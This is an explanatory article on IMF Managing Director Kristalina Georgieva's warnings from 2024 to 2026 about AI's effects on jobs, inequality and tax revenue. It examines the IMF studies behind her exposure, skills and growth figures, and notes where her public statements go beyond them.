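# Kristalina Georgieva on AI, jobs and inequality as head of the IMF

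## The January 2024 blog post and the study behind it

Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian economist, has been Managing Director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) since 2019. Since January 2024 she has warned repeatedly that artificial intelligence (AI) will change a large share of the world's jobs and will probably widen inequality unless governments act. She made this argument in a blog post on 14 January 2024, using figures from a study that the IMF's research department released the same month.

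The IMF is an organisation of governments. It describes its work as advising member countries on economic policy, lending to them, and training their officials. The IMF (2025) put its lending capacity at nearly $1 trillion. Each country has one governor on the top board, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. The Managing Director runs a staff of about 3,100 and chairs the Executive Board, which handles daily business. Finance ministries have a direct reason to listen to her because many finance ministers are IMF governors, some of their countries borrow from the IMF, and they would have to fund most of what she recommends.

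### What Georgieva wrote and said

Georgieva (2024) published *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let’s Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* on 14 January 2024, the day before the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of politicians and executives opened in Davos, Switzerland. She wrote that almost 40 percent of global employment "is exposed to AI". She put the share at about 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries.

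Exposure here means the overlap between the abilities an occupation needs and the things AI can do, so a job can be highly exposed without being in danger. Georgieva partly made this distinction, writing that roughly half the exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit from AI because it would make workers more productive. In the other half, she wrote, AI might take over key tasks, so that employers would need fewer workers, pay them less and hire less. She added that "in the most extreme cases, some of these jobs may disappear."

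She described two ways AI could increase inequality within countries. First, if AI mainly helps people who already earn a lot, their earnings will pull further away from everyone else's. Second, firms that adopt AI become more productive, which raises the return on capital, and high earners own much of that capital. She concluded that "in most scenarios, AI will likely worsen overall inequality", and that governments had to respond before the technology stoked social tensions further.

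Georgieva also worried that AI could widen inequality between countries. Poorer economies have fewer jobs exposed to AI, so they may face less disruption at first, but many lack the infrastructure and skilled workers to benefit from it and could fall behind over time.

Georgieva advised every government to build comprehensive safety nets (public support such as unemployment insurance) and to offer retraining to vulnerable workers. Her other advice depended on a country's score on the AI Preparedness Index, a new IMF measure of how ready 125 countries were for AI. The index covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. IMF staff rescaled each indicator so that the worst country gets 0 and the best gets 1, averaged the indicators within each area, and then averaged the four areas. Singapore, the United States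 and Denmark scored highest. Georgieva told advanced economies to focus on innovation and on regulation that would keep the public's trust. She told emerging and developing economies to start with digital infrastructure and digital skills, because the more advanced measures achieve little without them.

She was blunter in speech. In an interview with the news agency AFP, quoted in DW's *AI set to impact 60% of jobs in developed economies* (2024), she said that your job "may disappear altogether", or that AI might enhance it and raise your income. She called the technology "a little scary" and also "a tremendous opportunity for everyone". In a podcast interview that the World Economic Forum (2024) recorded at Davos, she warned that countries were unprepared, that inequality would grow, and that AI could make disinformation much worse. "Many jobs would evaporate", she said, or would pay so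 little that they made people's lives harder, whereas the post had said only that some jobs might disappear in extreme cases.

In the same interview, Georgieva also spoke at length about reasons for optimism. She expected the world economy to grow by about 3 percent a year, below the 3.8 percent average of the decade before the pandemic, and hoped that AI could raise productivity enough to close the gap. She cited John Maynard Keynes, who predicted during the Depression that technology would make his generation's grandchildren far richer, and called herself "a diehard optimist".

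Some of the coverage was less careful than the post. CNN (2024) reported that AI could "affect" almost 40 percent of jobs, though Georgieva had encouraged this wording by writing that 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies "may be impacted". CNN also reported that she warned of social unrest, particularly if younger workers used AI to get ahead while older ones struggled. She did not link the two; she mentioned the gap between younger and older workers in one passage and social tensions in another, about inequality in general. Her deputy Gita Gopinath was more careful at Davos. Whiting (2024), in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*, quotes her telling a session on banking that 40 percent of the global workforce is exposed and "that doesn't mean it's a bad thing".

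### How the study arrives at 40, 60 and 26 percent

The figures come from a Staff Discussion Note, a type of IMF paper that gives its authors' views, not the official position of the IMF or its management. Earlier studies had often treated an exposed job as a replaceable one. In *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) scored every occupation twice to separate the jobs AI might take over from those in which it might help.

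The exposure score comes from an existing index by the researchers Felten, Raj and Seamans, who compared 10 applications of AI with 52 human abilities. An occupation scores high if AI overlaps with the abilities that matter most in it. The score does not measure whether the overlap is good or bad for the worker.

For that, the authors turned to an index of complementarity, meaning the likelihood that AI will help the people in an occupation because society or the work itself still requires a human. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, had built it a few months earlier from O*NET, a public database that describes American occupations in detail. In slides from May 2024, Cazzaniga and colleagues list its six components:

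- communication, such as public speaking and face-to-face contact
- responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health
- physical conditions, such as outdoor work
- how critical the decisions are, and how bad an error would be
- how far the work resists routine and automation
- the education and training the job needs

The idea is that people will hesitate to leave AI unsupervised where a mistake could kill someone, however good the software is. Long training also counts in a worker's favour, because someone who has learned a difficult job can probably learn to run the AI tools.

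Judges and clerks show why one score is not enough. Both are highly exposed because AI has become good at handling text. But society is unlikely to let unsupervised software make judicial rulings, so judges will probably use AI to work faster. Clerks have much less of this protection, and AI may do their work instead.

Cazzaniga and colleagues then split each score at its median and sorted occupations into three groups. Surgeons, lawyers and judges have high exposure and high complementarity. Clerks and telemarketers have high exposure and low complementarity. Dishwashers and performers have low exposure, and for this group the researchers ignored complementarity because AI has little to do with the core of the job. They then counted how many people work in each group, using International Labour Organization employment data for 142 countries.

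Take 100 workers in an average advanced economy. Sixty of them are in exposed occupations: 27 where AI will more likely help and 33 where it may replace much of what they do. The other 40 have low exposure. The same count for the other two income groups looks like this:

| Per 100 workers | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
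| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 40 |
| Emerging markets | 16 | 24 | 60 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 74 |

The post's "roughly half" slightly understates the share of exposed jobs that AI may harm rather than help. That share is 55 percent in advanced economies, 60 percent in emerging markets and 69 percent in low-income countries. Poorer countries have fewer exposed workers, but a larger share of those workers are in clerical or similar jobs. Exposure also varies widely between individual countries. Nearly 70 percent of British employment is in highly exposed occupations, compared with 41 percent in Brazil and 26 percent in India, where most workers farm, practise a craft or do elementary manual work.

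"High exposure" means only that an occupation ranks above the median occupation, so about half of all occupations will always qualify, however capable AI is. The 60 percent figure therefore shows that rich countries employ many people in the kinds of work that AI is relatively good at. It does not estimate how many jobs AI can do, and it would stay the same after a large jump in AI's abilities if every occupation kept its rank. The paper acknowledges that both scores are relative, but "60 percent of jobs" sounds like an absolute quantity, and most people who heard it from Georgieva would have taken it as one.

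One weakness of the complementarity score is that Pizzinelli and colleagues chose the relevant features of work by their own judgement. They also expect the protection that high complementarity gives workers to weaken as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more. Cazzaniga and colleagues point out that this protection may also differ between countries, since a country with very few doctors might welcome medical advice from AI that a richer country would refuse.

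Georgieva's call for retraining draws on another part of the study, which followed workers in Britain and Brazil from job to job. When people with a degree left exposed, low-complementarity occupations, more than a third of them moved into high-complementarity ones. People without a degree made that move less often. Older workers who lost a job were less likely than others to have a new one within a year, which fits the post's concern for them. The study also describes a risk to young people that Georgieva left out. Many graduates start in clerical and similar jobs and move up in their twenties and thirties, so if firms need fewer people in those starting jobs, the next graduates may struggle to get in.

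### Inequality in the simulations

Counting exposed jobs cannot show who ends up richer. For that question the authors used a model of the British economy, which Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, later published in full. The core of it fits in one line. For each group of workers,

wage = (1 − α) × η × Y / l

where α is the share of the group's tasks that machines do, η is the weight of the group's output in the economy, Y is total output and l is the group's labour. AI raises α, which lowers pay. It raises η for workers whom AI complements, which raises their pay, but the weights of all groups must add up to one, so other groups lose what these gain. And it raises Y, which helps everybody. Suppose machines go from 40 to 46 percent of a group's tasks. The first factor drops from 0.60 to 0.54 and pay falls by a tenth, but if output also grows by 10 percent,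 the loss nearly vanishes.

Cazzaniga and colleagues assumed, rather than estimated, that labour's share of national income would fall by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in Britain between 1980 and 2014. They spread the fall across workers according to their exposure to AI, then ran three scenarios.

With **low complementarity**, output grows by almost 10 percent. High earners do the most exposed work, so they lose the most tasks. Their labour income falls, which reduces wage inequality. Their total income still rises because they own assets and the return on assets goes up.

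With **high complementarity**, output grows by about as much, but demand shifts towards the occupations that AI helps, which better-paid people tend to hold. Wage inequality increases, and the total income of low earners falls by 2 percent while incomes at the top rise by almost 8 percent.

The **high complementarity and high productivity** scenario adds close to 1.5 percentage points a year to workers' productivity growth over the first ten years. Output grows by 16 percent and everyone gains, from 2 percent for low earners to almost 14 percent for high earners. Wage inequality increases here too.

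Wealth inequality rises in all three scenarios and wage inequality in two of them, so Georgieva's "in most scenarios" is fair, though two further runs in an annex complicate it slightly. Inequality rose when task losses were spread evenly across all workers and complementarity was kept. Income inequality fell when exposure rose with income and complementarity was switched off, because the extra capital income at the top did not make up for the lost pay.

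But it is only a count of scenarios with no probabilities attached, and three or five hand-picked runs cannot show that an outcome is likely. The effect on wages depends mostly on how strongly AI complements high earners, which the study assumes rather than estimates. The study also leaves out any change in taxes and benefits, which could alter the result in either direction.

The finished version of the model considerably weakens one of Georgieva's two routes to higher inequality, the one through wages. Rockall and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on the 2024 note, report changes in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 100, when one person has everything. Without complementarity, the wage Gini falls by 1.73 points. With complementarity, it falls by 0.22 points, whereas wage inequality rose in the 2024 note. The wealth Gini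 rises by about 7 points in both cases. When firms can choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt more, because replacing expensive staff saves the most money. The wage Gini then falls by 3.91 points and the wealth Gini rises by 13.67.

So by 2025 the case for rising inequality within countries rested almost entirely on capital ownership. The size of that effect is also somewhat doubtful. The same model gives a rise of 6.89 points in the wealth Gini for the older wave of automation, nearly the same as for AI. The researchers had assumed the same shift from labour to capital in both cases, and much of the result follows from that assumption. Workers in the model lose tasks and pay, but nobody becomes unemployed or changes occupation, so the simulations cannot support Georgieva's remark about jobs evaporating.

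Her worry about inequality between countries has held up better. The 2024 note argued, without a simulation, that firms might bring call-centre work back from emerging markets and let AI do it, and that capital might flow to the countries best prepared for the technology. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) modelled the world economy in *The Global Impact of AI* and found that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

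### Fixed jobs, identical tasks and no dates

Cazzaniga and colleagues list several caveats about all their exposure figures. They assume that the mix of jobs and the tasks in each job stay fixed, though people retrain, occupations change and new ones appear. They therefore advise reading the results as a picture of the short to medium term. They also treat everyone in an occupation alike. High complementarity protects an occupation more than it protects any particular person in it, since a lawyer who uses AI well may take work from one who does not.

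They also assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, which looks wrong for poorer countries. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) measured tasks country by country and found much lower exposure in low-income countries than in rich ones, largely because people with the same job title do different work. If this finding is right, the 26 percent figure overstates how exposed low-income countries are.

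"Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work" gives no dates for these effects. It likens the uncertainty to that around the arrival of electricity and describes the pace of adoption as difficult to foresee, since firms have to invest and reorganise before they gain much from AI. Its simulations compare an economy before AI with the same economy after it has fully adjusted. In the high-productivity scenario, most of the gains come within ten years of adoption, but the paper does not estimate when those ten years begin. Georgieva gave no timetable in her post either. She compared AI to a tsunami later, in May.

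## Warnings about speed and entry-level jobs, May 2024 to March 2026

On 13 May 2024 Georgieva spoke publicly at the University of Zurich with Thomas Jordan, then head of the Swiss central bank. She said that AI was hitting the labour market "like a tsunami" and that there was "very little time to get people ready for it". Revill reported for Reuters, in *Artificial intelligence hitting labour forces like a “tsunami”*, that AI was likely to affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent worldwide within two years.

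The two-year deadline rests on one reporter's paraphrase, Revill's, rather than a direct quotation from Georgieva. Fox Business' *AI is like a 'tsunami' hitting the labor force, IMF chief says* drew on Reuters and gave both percentages but not the deadline. So did Confino (2024) in Fortune, in *AI will hit the labor market like a ‘tsunami,’ IMF chief warns*. The organiser, the Swiss Institute of International Studies (SIAF), had promised a live broadcast and a replay, but its event page, *The Managing Director of the IMF in dialogue with the Chairman* (2024), has no transcript.

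It also has no basis in the IMF's January study, which gave no dates. Georgieva may have meant that many workers would start to notice AI within two years, which is a much weaker claim. Near the end of the two years, she repeated the percentages in Business Today's interview *Labour Market Faces an AI Tsunami, says IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva* and said that AI would affect these jobs "in the next few years".

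Confino thought Georgieva sounded more worried than in January. She did sound more worried than in her January blog post, but she had already talked about jobs evaporating at Davos that month. Her urgency in Zurich was new, though she still expected a large rise in productivity if governments managed AI well.

Georgieva's harshest sentence about job losses appeared in *Economic Possibilities for My Grandchildren*, an essay she published in June 2024, based on a lecture she had given in Cambridge that March. She wrote that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, and that half of those "may simply be rendered obsolete". Her January post had been much more careful about the same half, and the IMF study behind both texts did not estimate how many jobs would become obsolete. She asked governments for digital infrastructure, retraining, and shared global principles on the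 use of AI, which she called guardrails.

In her November 2024 *Opening Remarks at the 12th IMF Statistical Forum*, Georgieva (2024) said call centres had reported productivity gains of 34 percent among new and lower-skilled workers. In contrast to her warnings, this could be good for entry-level jobs. If AI helps beginners most, firms get more out of each one and might hire more of them. They might also manage with fewer, and the figure doesn't show which will happen. Her main request that day was for better data on what AI does to the economy.

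### "AI: Lifting All Boats"

On 22 January 2025 (Digital Watch, *AI*, 2025), Georgieva joined a Davos session on whether poorer countries would share in the benefits of AI. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, she names three gaps between rich and poor countries. She had already written in her 2024 post that poor countries are less prepared for AI and have fewer jobs exposed to it. She was most troubled by the third gap, in turning AI into economic growth, where she said low-income countries were about 50 percent behind advanced economies. That estimate came from research the IMF had yet to publish, and it fits what Cerutti and colleagues later found.

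The moderator suggested that people in poor countries could benefit without building any AI. Georgieva agreed that a phone was enough to get a diagnosis, a storm warning or advice on when to take a crop to market. But she argued that AI would add to a country's growth only if the country could also produce data and run the systems, which takes far more energy and infrastructure.

Georgieva wanted neighbouring countries to pool their efforts, adopt the same rules and share scarce specialists. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had just told the panel that Europe has 14 times as many data scientists per person as Africa. The IMF already reviews the eurozone as a group, and Georgieva said she was thinking of doing the same for other regions. When a university president asked whether companies, schools or somebody else should retrain workers, she answered "all of the above".

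### What employers asked for

Until January 2026, Georgieva had relied mainly on estimates of what AI might do to each occupation. On 14 January the IMF released a Staff Discussion Note that looked at what employers were asking for, and Georgieva presented it in a blog post the same day. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used millions of online job advertisements that the data company Lightcast had collected in the United States, Britain, Germany, Denmark, Brazil and South Africa.

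Lightcast sorts the requirements in these advertisements into more than 30,000 skills. Jaumotte and colleagues called a skill new if less than 1 percent of the American advertisements that mentioned it between 2010 and 2024 came from 2010 or 2011, after an adjustment for the changing number of advertisements.

A skill counts as "new" if it has appeared since about 2012, whether or not it involves AI. Examples include Amazon's cloud service, TikTok and remote health care. Information technology makes up more than half of the new skills, and AI makes up nearly a third of those technology skills. The list of fastest-growing new skills in Germany in 2024 begins with generative AI but also includes milling cutters and industrial dishwashers, so the method evidently picks up some changes in how employers word their advertisements.

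Georgieva (2026), in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*, reported that one in 10 job advertisements in advanced economies asked for at least one new skill, compared with one in 20 in emerging economies. The figure for emerging economies covers only Brazil and South Africa. Online advertisements there over-represent office and professional work, so the researchers adjusted the figures to match the jobs people hold. They did not adjust the headline figures for advanced economies. Doing so would have lowered them by about 2 percentage points, so part of the gap between advanced and emerging economies comes from the method.

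Pay was about 3 percent higher in advertisements that asked for a new skill. For four or more new skills, it was 15 percent higher in Britain and 8.5 percent higher in the United States. Jaumotte and colleagues compared advertisements from the same year, county, industry and occupation that listed the same number of skills, but the controls they describe do not include the employer. They also found that more productive firms ask for more new skills. Such firms may pay better anyway, so a worker who learns one new skill may not earn 3 percent more.

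In Britain, job advertisements that mention AI skills offer 7.5 to 8 percent higher pay. In the United States, only people who build AI systems get a premium of that size. Advertisements listing skill in using AI tools offer about 2 percent more, slightly less than those listing other new skills. This matters for retraining because most workers who retrain will learn to use AI rather than build it.

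### How the middle falls behind

The study also covered how everyone else in a region is affected when employers start to want new skills. High and low earners gain, while people in between fall behind. For example, when a hospital hires a data analyst at a high salary, the analyst eats out more often, and a local restaurant takes on another waiter. A clerk in the hospital's billing office benefits from neither the higher salary nor the extra restaurant spending, and software may be taking over the clerk's routine work.

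The American results fit this account. Between 2013 and 2023, each extra percentage point in the share of job advertisements asking for new skills was accompanied by a rise of 2.3 percent in a region's average wages and 1.3 percent in its employment. Managers and engineers gained most, and low-skilled workers gained too. The effects for middle-skilled office and factory workers were smaller and not statistically significant.

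Georgieva's word for the middle, "squeezed", is a little strong. Jaumotte and colleagues found no clear gain for these workers, but they did not find a loss. They also did not measure spending in restaurants, and inferred its role from the gains of low-skilled workers.

How far can we read these results as cause and effect? A booming region might demand new skills because it is booming, so the researchers could not simply compare regions. They predicted each region's demand from older information instead:

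predicted demand = sum over occupations of (share of local workers in the occupation in 2000 × share of early advertisements for it that asked for new skills)

The early advertisements came from California and Britain in 2013. Suppose 12 percent of advertisements for professional jobs listed new skills, compared with 2 percent for other jobs. A region where 30 percent of workers were professionals in 2000 would then have a predicted demand of 5 percent (0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2), and a region with 10 percent professionals would have 3 percent. The researchers tested whether regions with higher predicted demand did better. This is better evidence than a plain correlation because local events after 2013 cannot have changed a region's mix of jobs in 2000.

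The method works only if places with many professionals in 2000 had no other reason to pull ahead. The authors controlled for education, industry and age, and report that their predictions passed a standard statistical test of whether the Californian and British predictions agree. Both predictions use the same local job mix, so they could agree and still share the same error.

Another weakness of the employment result is that many of the extra workers may have moved in from elsewhere, in which case some of the gain in one region is a loss in another. Over the whole decade, the estimates imply a 4.3 percent rise in employment but a 5.3 percent rise in population. In Germany, where the researchers could study only 2019 to 2023, wages rose by 0.9 percent for each percentage point and employment did not change significantly.

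### AI skills and vulnerable jobs

The results for AI skills alone are worse. Regions where employers asked for more of them had no overall gain in employment. In occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, such as clerical work, employment after five years was 6.3 percent lower for each extra percentage point in the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills. That share had grown by 0.57 points, and multiplying the two gives the 3.6 percent that Georgieva quoted. Exposed workers in high-complementarity jobs saw no significant change.

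Jaumotte and colleagues compared employment in a region before and after its job advertisements began to mention AI skills, using regions where they did not yet do so as a baseline. They are right to describe the result mostly as a link, because AI skills tend to appear first in technology hubs, where high rents could drive out clerical workers even if AI had no effect.

Timing is a bigger problem with reading the 3.6 percent as an effect of chatbots. The employment data end in 2023, so a result five years after AI skills arrived can come only from places where they arrived by 2018, about four years before ChatGPT. The figure mostly reflects an older generation of AI, and the effect of the current one could be larger or smaller.

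Georgieva called the result a challenge for young people starting their careers. The researchers did not estimate the effect by age, and the 3.6 percent figure is not specific to entry-level jobs. Her inference is reasonable, but it also depends on young workers, especially young graduates, being more likely to hold the vulnerable jobs. Jaumotte and colleagues support that claim with earlier IMF work and American studies of hiring since ChatGPT.

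### Which countries lack skills

Georgieva's post also introduced a Skill Imbalance Index, which compares each country's demand for new skills with its supply. The researchers estimated demand from a country's mix of occupations and supply from what its recent graduates had studied. For both, they assumed that American patterns apply everywhere, so a Polish engineering graduate is treated as having as many new skills as an American one. They then expressed both numbers relative to the United States and subtracted one from the other.

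Georgieva said Brazil, Mexico and Sweden had high demand for skills but relatively low supply, and advised them to invest in training and in science and technology education. She said Australia, Ireland and Poland had plenty of skilled workers but modest demand for them, and advised them to encourage innovation and make it easier for firms to borrow.

This misdescribes some of the countries. Among the 36 in the study, Brazil ranks third from last on demand and Mexico second from last. Their demand looks high only relative to their even smaller supply of graduates. Ireland, described as having modest demand, ranks ninth, ahead of the United States. If Brazil trains many more people and its firms still want few of them, the graduates may struggle to find work that uses their skills. Georgieva's post recommends both training and support for innovative firms where demand and supply are both low,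 which seems to suit Brazil better.

### Young people and the middle class

At Davos a week later, on 20 January, Georgieva used the study as the basis for a warning. In the panel recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026), she again called AI a tsunami hitting the labour market and added that "even in the best-prepared countries, I don't think we are prepared enough". She said AI had reduced the IMF's own translation and interpretation team from 200 people to 50, but had made its research analysts more productive. Translators are trained professionals, so her clearest example of displacement did not involve entry-level jobs.

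On 23 January she said that young people find it harder to get a good position because "tasks that are eliminated are usually what entry-level jobs present" (Fortune, 2026). She added that the middle class would "inevitably" be affected. Jaumotte and colleagues had written only that new skills were "potentially contributing" to a shrinking middle class. They had studied occupations, and one person's occupation does not determine whether their household is middle-income.

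In January 2024 she had worried more about older workers. An IMF study published that month had already raised the risk to new graduates, but that risk became her main theme only two years later.

She was more reassuring in a podcast interview for the World Economic Forum at the same Davos meeting, where she said the fear that AI would shrink employment "so far is not proven by data". She cited the 1.3 percent rise in employment as evidence, but that figure covers every new skill, from cloud computing to social media. The result for AI skills would have supported her claim better, because it showed no overall gain in employment but no clear overall loss either.

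Georgieva repeated the confusion in an interview with Business Today, given at the February AI summit in New Delhi and published on 10 March. She said that one in 10 American jobs already required "AI-enhanced skills". In the study, one in 10 is the share of advertisements that ask for any new skill. AI skills appeared in almost 5 percent of American advertisements by 2025.

### Schools, training and safety nets

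Her advice on education became more specific over these months. In the January post she wanted students to learn cognitive, creative and technical skills that complement AI. She also warned that demand for technology skills might not mean many more jobs for technology specialists, since AI can do much of their work. In the Davos podcast she said schools should teach "learning how to learn", because nobody knows what the jobs of the future will be. She also wanted governments to give companies a reason to train their staff.

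The post also included advice that was not in her 2024 post. She wrote that affordable housing and flexible working would help people reach new jobs, and that governments should watch for large firms that buy smaller ones to get their skilled staff.

In Dubai on 3 February she said young people and the middle class would be hit hardest, according to the IMF's summary, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Enhancing Countries' Preparedness* (2026). She suggested public money for retraining, including programmes for particular industries, and said taxes should not favour automation over people. In New Delhi she recommended Denmark's safety net as a model. India had just made its labour market more flexible, and she urged it to combine that flexibility with security for people who lose their jobs.

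The evidence for these remedies is weaker than the evidence for the problem. In German regions with little retraining, employment fell as demand for new skills grew. Regions with more retraining did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the United States, employment grew less where unemployment benefits were more generous. Jaumotte and colleagues respond that governments should tie benefits to retraining, but caution that they did not measure the policies' causal effects. The results do not prove that training or benefits work, nor do they show that they fail.

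Georgieva also proposed little for the graduates she was most worried about. Better schooling prepares young people for work, but it does not make firms hire them if software already does the simple tasks that beginners used to learn on. The study recommends apprenticeships, internships and better career guidance, but her January post mentions none of them. In the Davos podcast she said only that policymakers needed to think about how to "buffer" the effect on the young.

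## Tax revenue, safeguards and international cooperation, April to November 2026

In April 2026 Georgieva's main subject was the war in the Middle East. Her speech before that month's Spring Meetings was titled "Cushioning the Middle East War Shock" (IMF, 2026). She told delegates that "our focus will be on how best to weather this latest shock" (The NewsMarket, *IMF Spring Meeting Curtain Raiser*, 2026).

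By August, Georgieva was citing AI as one reason the world economy had held up better during the war than the IMF had feared. At a press roundtable in Washington on 25 August, she described "literally a tug of war" between a negative supply shock from the war and a positive demand shock from AI, according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026). The war had made energy scarce and expensive, while companies' heavy spending on data centres and their equipment raised growth, whether or not AI had yet raised productivity.

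This gave her much more to discuss than jobs. The same spending also added to inflation and financial risk and helped some countries far more than others.

### Countries inside and outside the supply chain

On 7 October Georgieva gave a speech in Singapore to preview the IMF and World Bank's Annual Meetings, which opened in Bangkok the following week. "Love it, hate it or fear it, AI is here", she said (ABC News, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*, 2026). She argued that the AI boom was adding to inequality because it was bypassing most countries. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were among those benefiting, and seven of the ten leading countries in AI-related trade were in the Asia-Pacific.

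In 2024 Georgieva feared that poor countries would lack the infrastructure and skills to use AI. By 2026 she was describing a gap that had already opened between economies that supply the AI build-out and those that do not. This gap does not run neatly between rich and poor countries, since China and India are both emerging economies. Countries outside the supply chain can lose from the boom, because data centres increase demand for energy, which raises the price of fuel, fertiliser and food.

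The growth forecasts support her only in part. According to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026), she told the IMF's governors on 16 October that the forecast for world growth in 2026 was 3.1 percent, the same as a year earlier, with upgrades for technology leaders and severe downgrades for economies suffering from conflict and inflation. But AsiaOne's *IMF chief warns energy shock, growing debt and AI risks threaten global growth* (2026) reports that the biggest downgrades went to countries ravaged by war, such as Ukraine and the Gulf states. The gap between upgrades and downgrades therefore reflects the wars as well as AI, and it does not show how much of the damage comes from being outside the supply chain.

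Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank, was more hopeful about countries that build no AI of their own. He promoted "small AI", meaning cheap applications designed for local languages and budgets. His example was an Indian farmer who cannot read but can point a phone at a diseased plant and find the right insecticide (Tham, 2026, *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads*). At Davos in 2025, Georgieva had doubted that such uses would be enough to raise a country's growth.

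### Growth of 0.8 points or half a point

Georgieva's estimate of how much AI could add to growth seems to have fallen during 2026. In New Delhi in February, she said it could raise annual world growth by "as much as" 0.8 percentage points, according to South Asian Herald's *IMF Chief Kristalina Georgieva Says AI Could Boost Global GDP* (2026). In her 15 October blog post, *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), she put the gain "on the order of half a percentage point annually" over the next decade.

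The February figure, 0.8 points of extra world growth a year, is an upper limit. The October figure of half a point looks more like a central estimate, though in Singapore she said AI could add that much if done right. So the IMF may not have become more pessimistic. The difference still matters, because after ten years an extra half point a year makes the world economy about 5 percent larger than it would otherwise be, and an extra 0.8 points makes it about 8 percent larger. In January 2024 she had hoped AI could close the gap between 3 and 3.8 percent growth. The February figure would just close that gap, and the October figure would close a little over half of it.

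On 12 October she also gave a regional figure of up to one percentage point for the advanced economies of Asia, and said this would "more than offset" the drag from ageing populations. The figure is again an upper limit, and it applies to a group of countries that is unusually well placed.

None of these estimates measures the current investment boom. In her October post, Georgieva called this investment a demand shock and the hoped-for rise in productivity a future supply shock. Building a data centre adds to output while construction lasts. The half point depends on how people later use the centre, and she wrote that such transformations "rarely happen overnight".

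She also worried about the delay between the spending and the benefits. Her post says that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, increased their share of investment-grade bond issuance from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. They also invest in AI laboratories that buy computing capacity from them, so disappointing earnings at one company could quickly hurt the others. Foreign investors would share the losses. AI also helps attackers find and exploit software flaws faster, and a successful attack on payments or bank deposits could damage confidence well beyond the targeted bank. She asked regulators to use existing capital and concentration rules and to test whether banks can withstand such attacks.

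### One week of statements about jobs

On 12 October Georgieva again compared AI to a tsunami. "It is a slow-moving tsunami, but tsunami none the less", she told a panel in Bangkok, as quoted in The Business Times' *IMF chief alarmed at ‘slow-moving tsunami’ of AI for jobs, taxes* (2026). She had not called it slow-moving before, and in Zurich in 2024 she had used the same image to say that there was very little time.

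Banga and Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, sat on this panel with her. She and Tharman were also due to talk after her Singapore speech five days earlier, according to the IMF's *Coming Soon* (2026), but the tsunami remark and Tharman's warnings about first jobs both come from Bangkok.

Reports of the panel differ on how she described AI's effect on demand for workers. The Business Times, citing Bloomberg, paraphrases her as saying that AI was already hollowing out demand for many human workers. Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming*, quotes her directly: "Burst the myth that AI is shrinking demand for people". AI was "shifting demand for people now", she said, though that might change. The two versions are compatible if the first refers to workers who do routine tasks and the second to workers as a whole.

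Three days later, she wrote in her post that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market". She added that it was too early to predict the toll on employment, but that the nature of work was changing and the change would probably accelerate. The same post cites IMF research on the Asia-Pacific region in which employers' demand "declined about 10 percent in highly AI-exposed occupations". Given that decline, "no apparent impact on total employment" would have been clearer, and is presumably what she meant. Total employment can hold steady while employers want fewer people in some occupations and more in others.

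On 16 October, at another Bangkok panel, Georgieva went further and said that "the net impact is positive". *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that she based this on an IMF study, which found that about 10 percent of jobs might be transformed or newly created, that repetitive work would disappear, and that people who gained from the investment boom would spend more on services, creating jobs there.

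This again appears to draw on the January study of job advertisements, which found a gain in employment for new skills in general but not for AI skills. Georgieva had already overstated that result in February, when she said that each person hired into an AI-related role led to a net 1.3 additional jobs. She was closer to the study four days before the October panel when, by Fore's account, she said that people with AI skills were earning more but that this had not led to broad growth in jobs.

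She did not think a positive total was enough. She said that "services don't pay a lot" and that young people who would once have started in routine professional work were now serving coffee. She still worried "first and foremost" about entry-level workers.

Tharman had a more direct proposal for young people than Georgieva did. He wanted governments to work with companies so that new graduates get a first job, and universities to build work placements into their courses. He thought this had to be a lasting change, not a crisis measure, because a graduate who waits a year for work loses skills and then competes with the next year's graduates. Georgieva's post again recommends training young people to use AI.

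### Why AI could erode the tax base

Georgieva's most important addition to her argument in October concerned public money. She warned that AI could shift a larger share of income from workers to the owners of companies and machines. Governments raise much of their revenue from wages, so if they tax income from capital at a lower rate, this shift would reduce revenue as a share of the economy. At the same time, more people may need retraining or unemployment benefits. Fore reports that people who lose work also spend less, which reduces revenue from taxes on spending.

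A simple example, with tax rates chosen only for illustration, shows how large the effect might be. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. It taxes wages at 40 percent and capital income at 20 percent:

revenue = 0.40 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 = 32

Now let 5 points of income move from wages to capital, which is close to the shift that the IMF's 2024 simulations assumed:

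revenue = 0.40 × 55 + 0.20 × 45 = 31

The country loses about 3 percent of its revenue. But if AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, as Georgieva estimates, the economy would be roughly 5 percent larger after a decade and revenue would be about 32.6. Overall, AI would slightly increase revenue in this example, but the extra 0.6 would have to pay for all the additional training and support.

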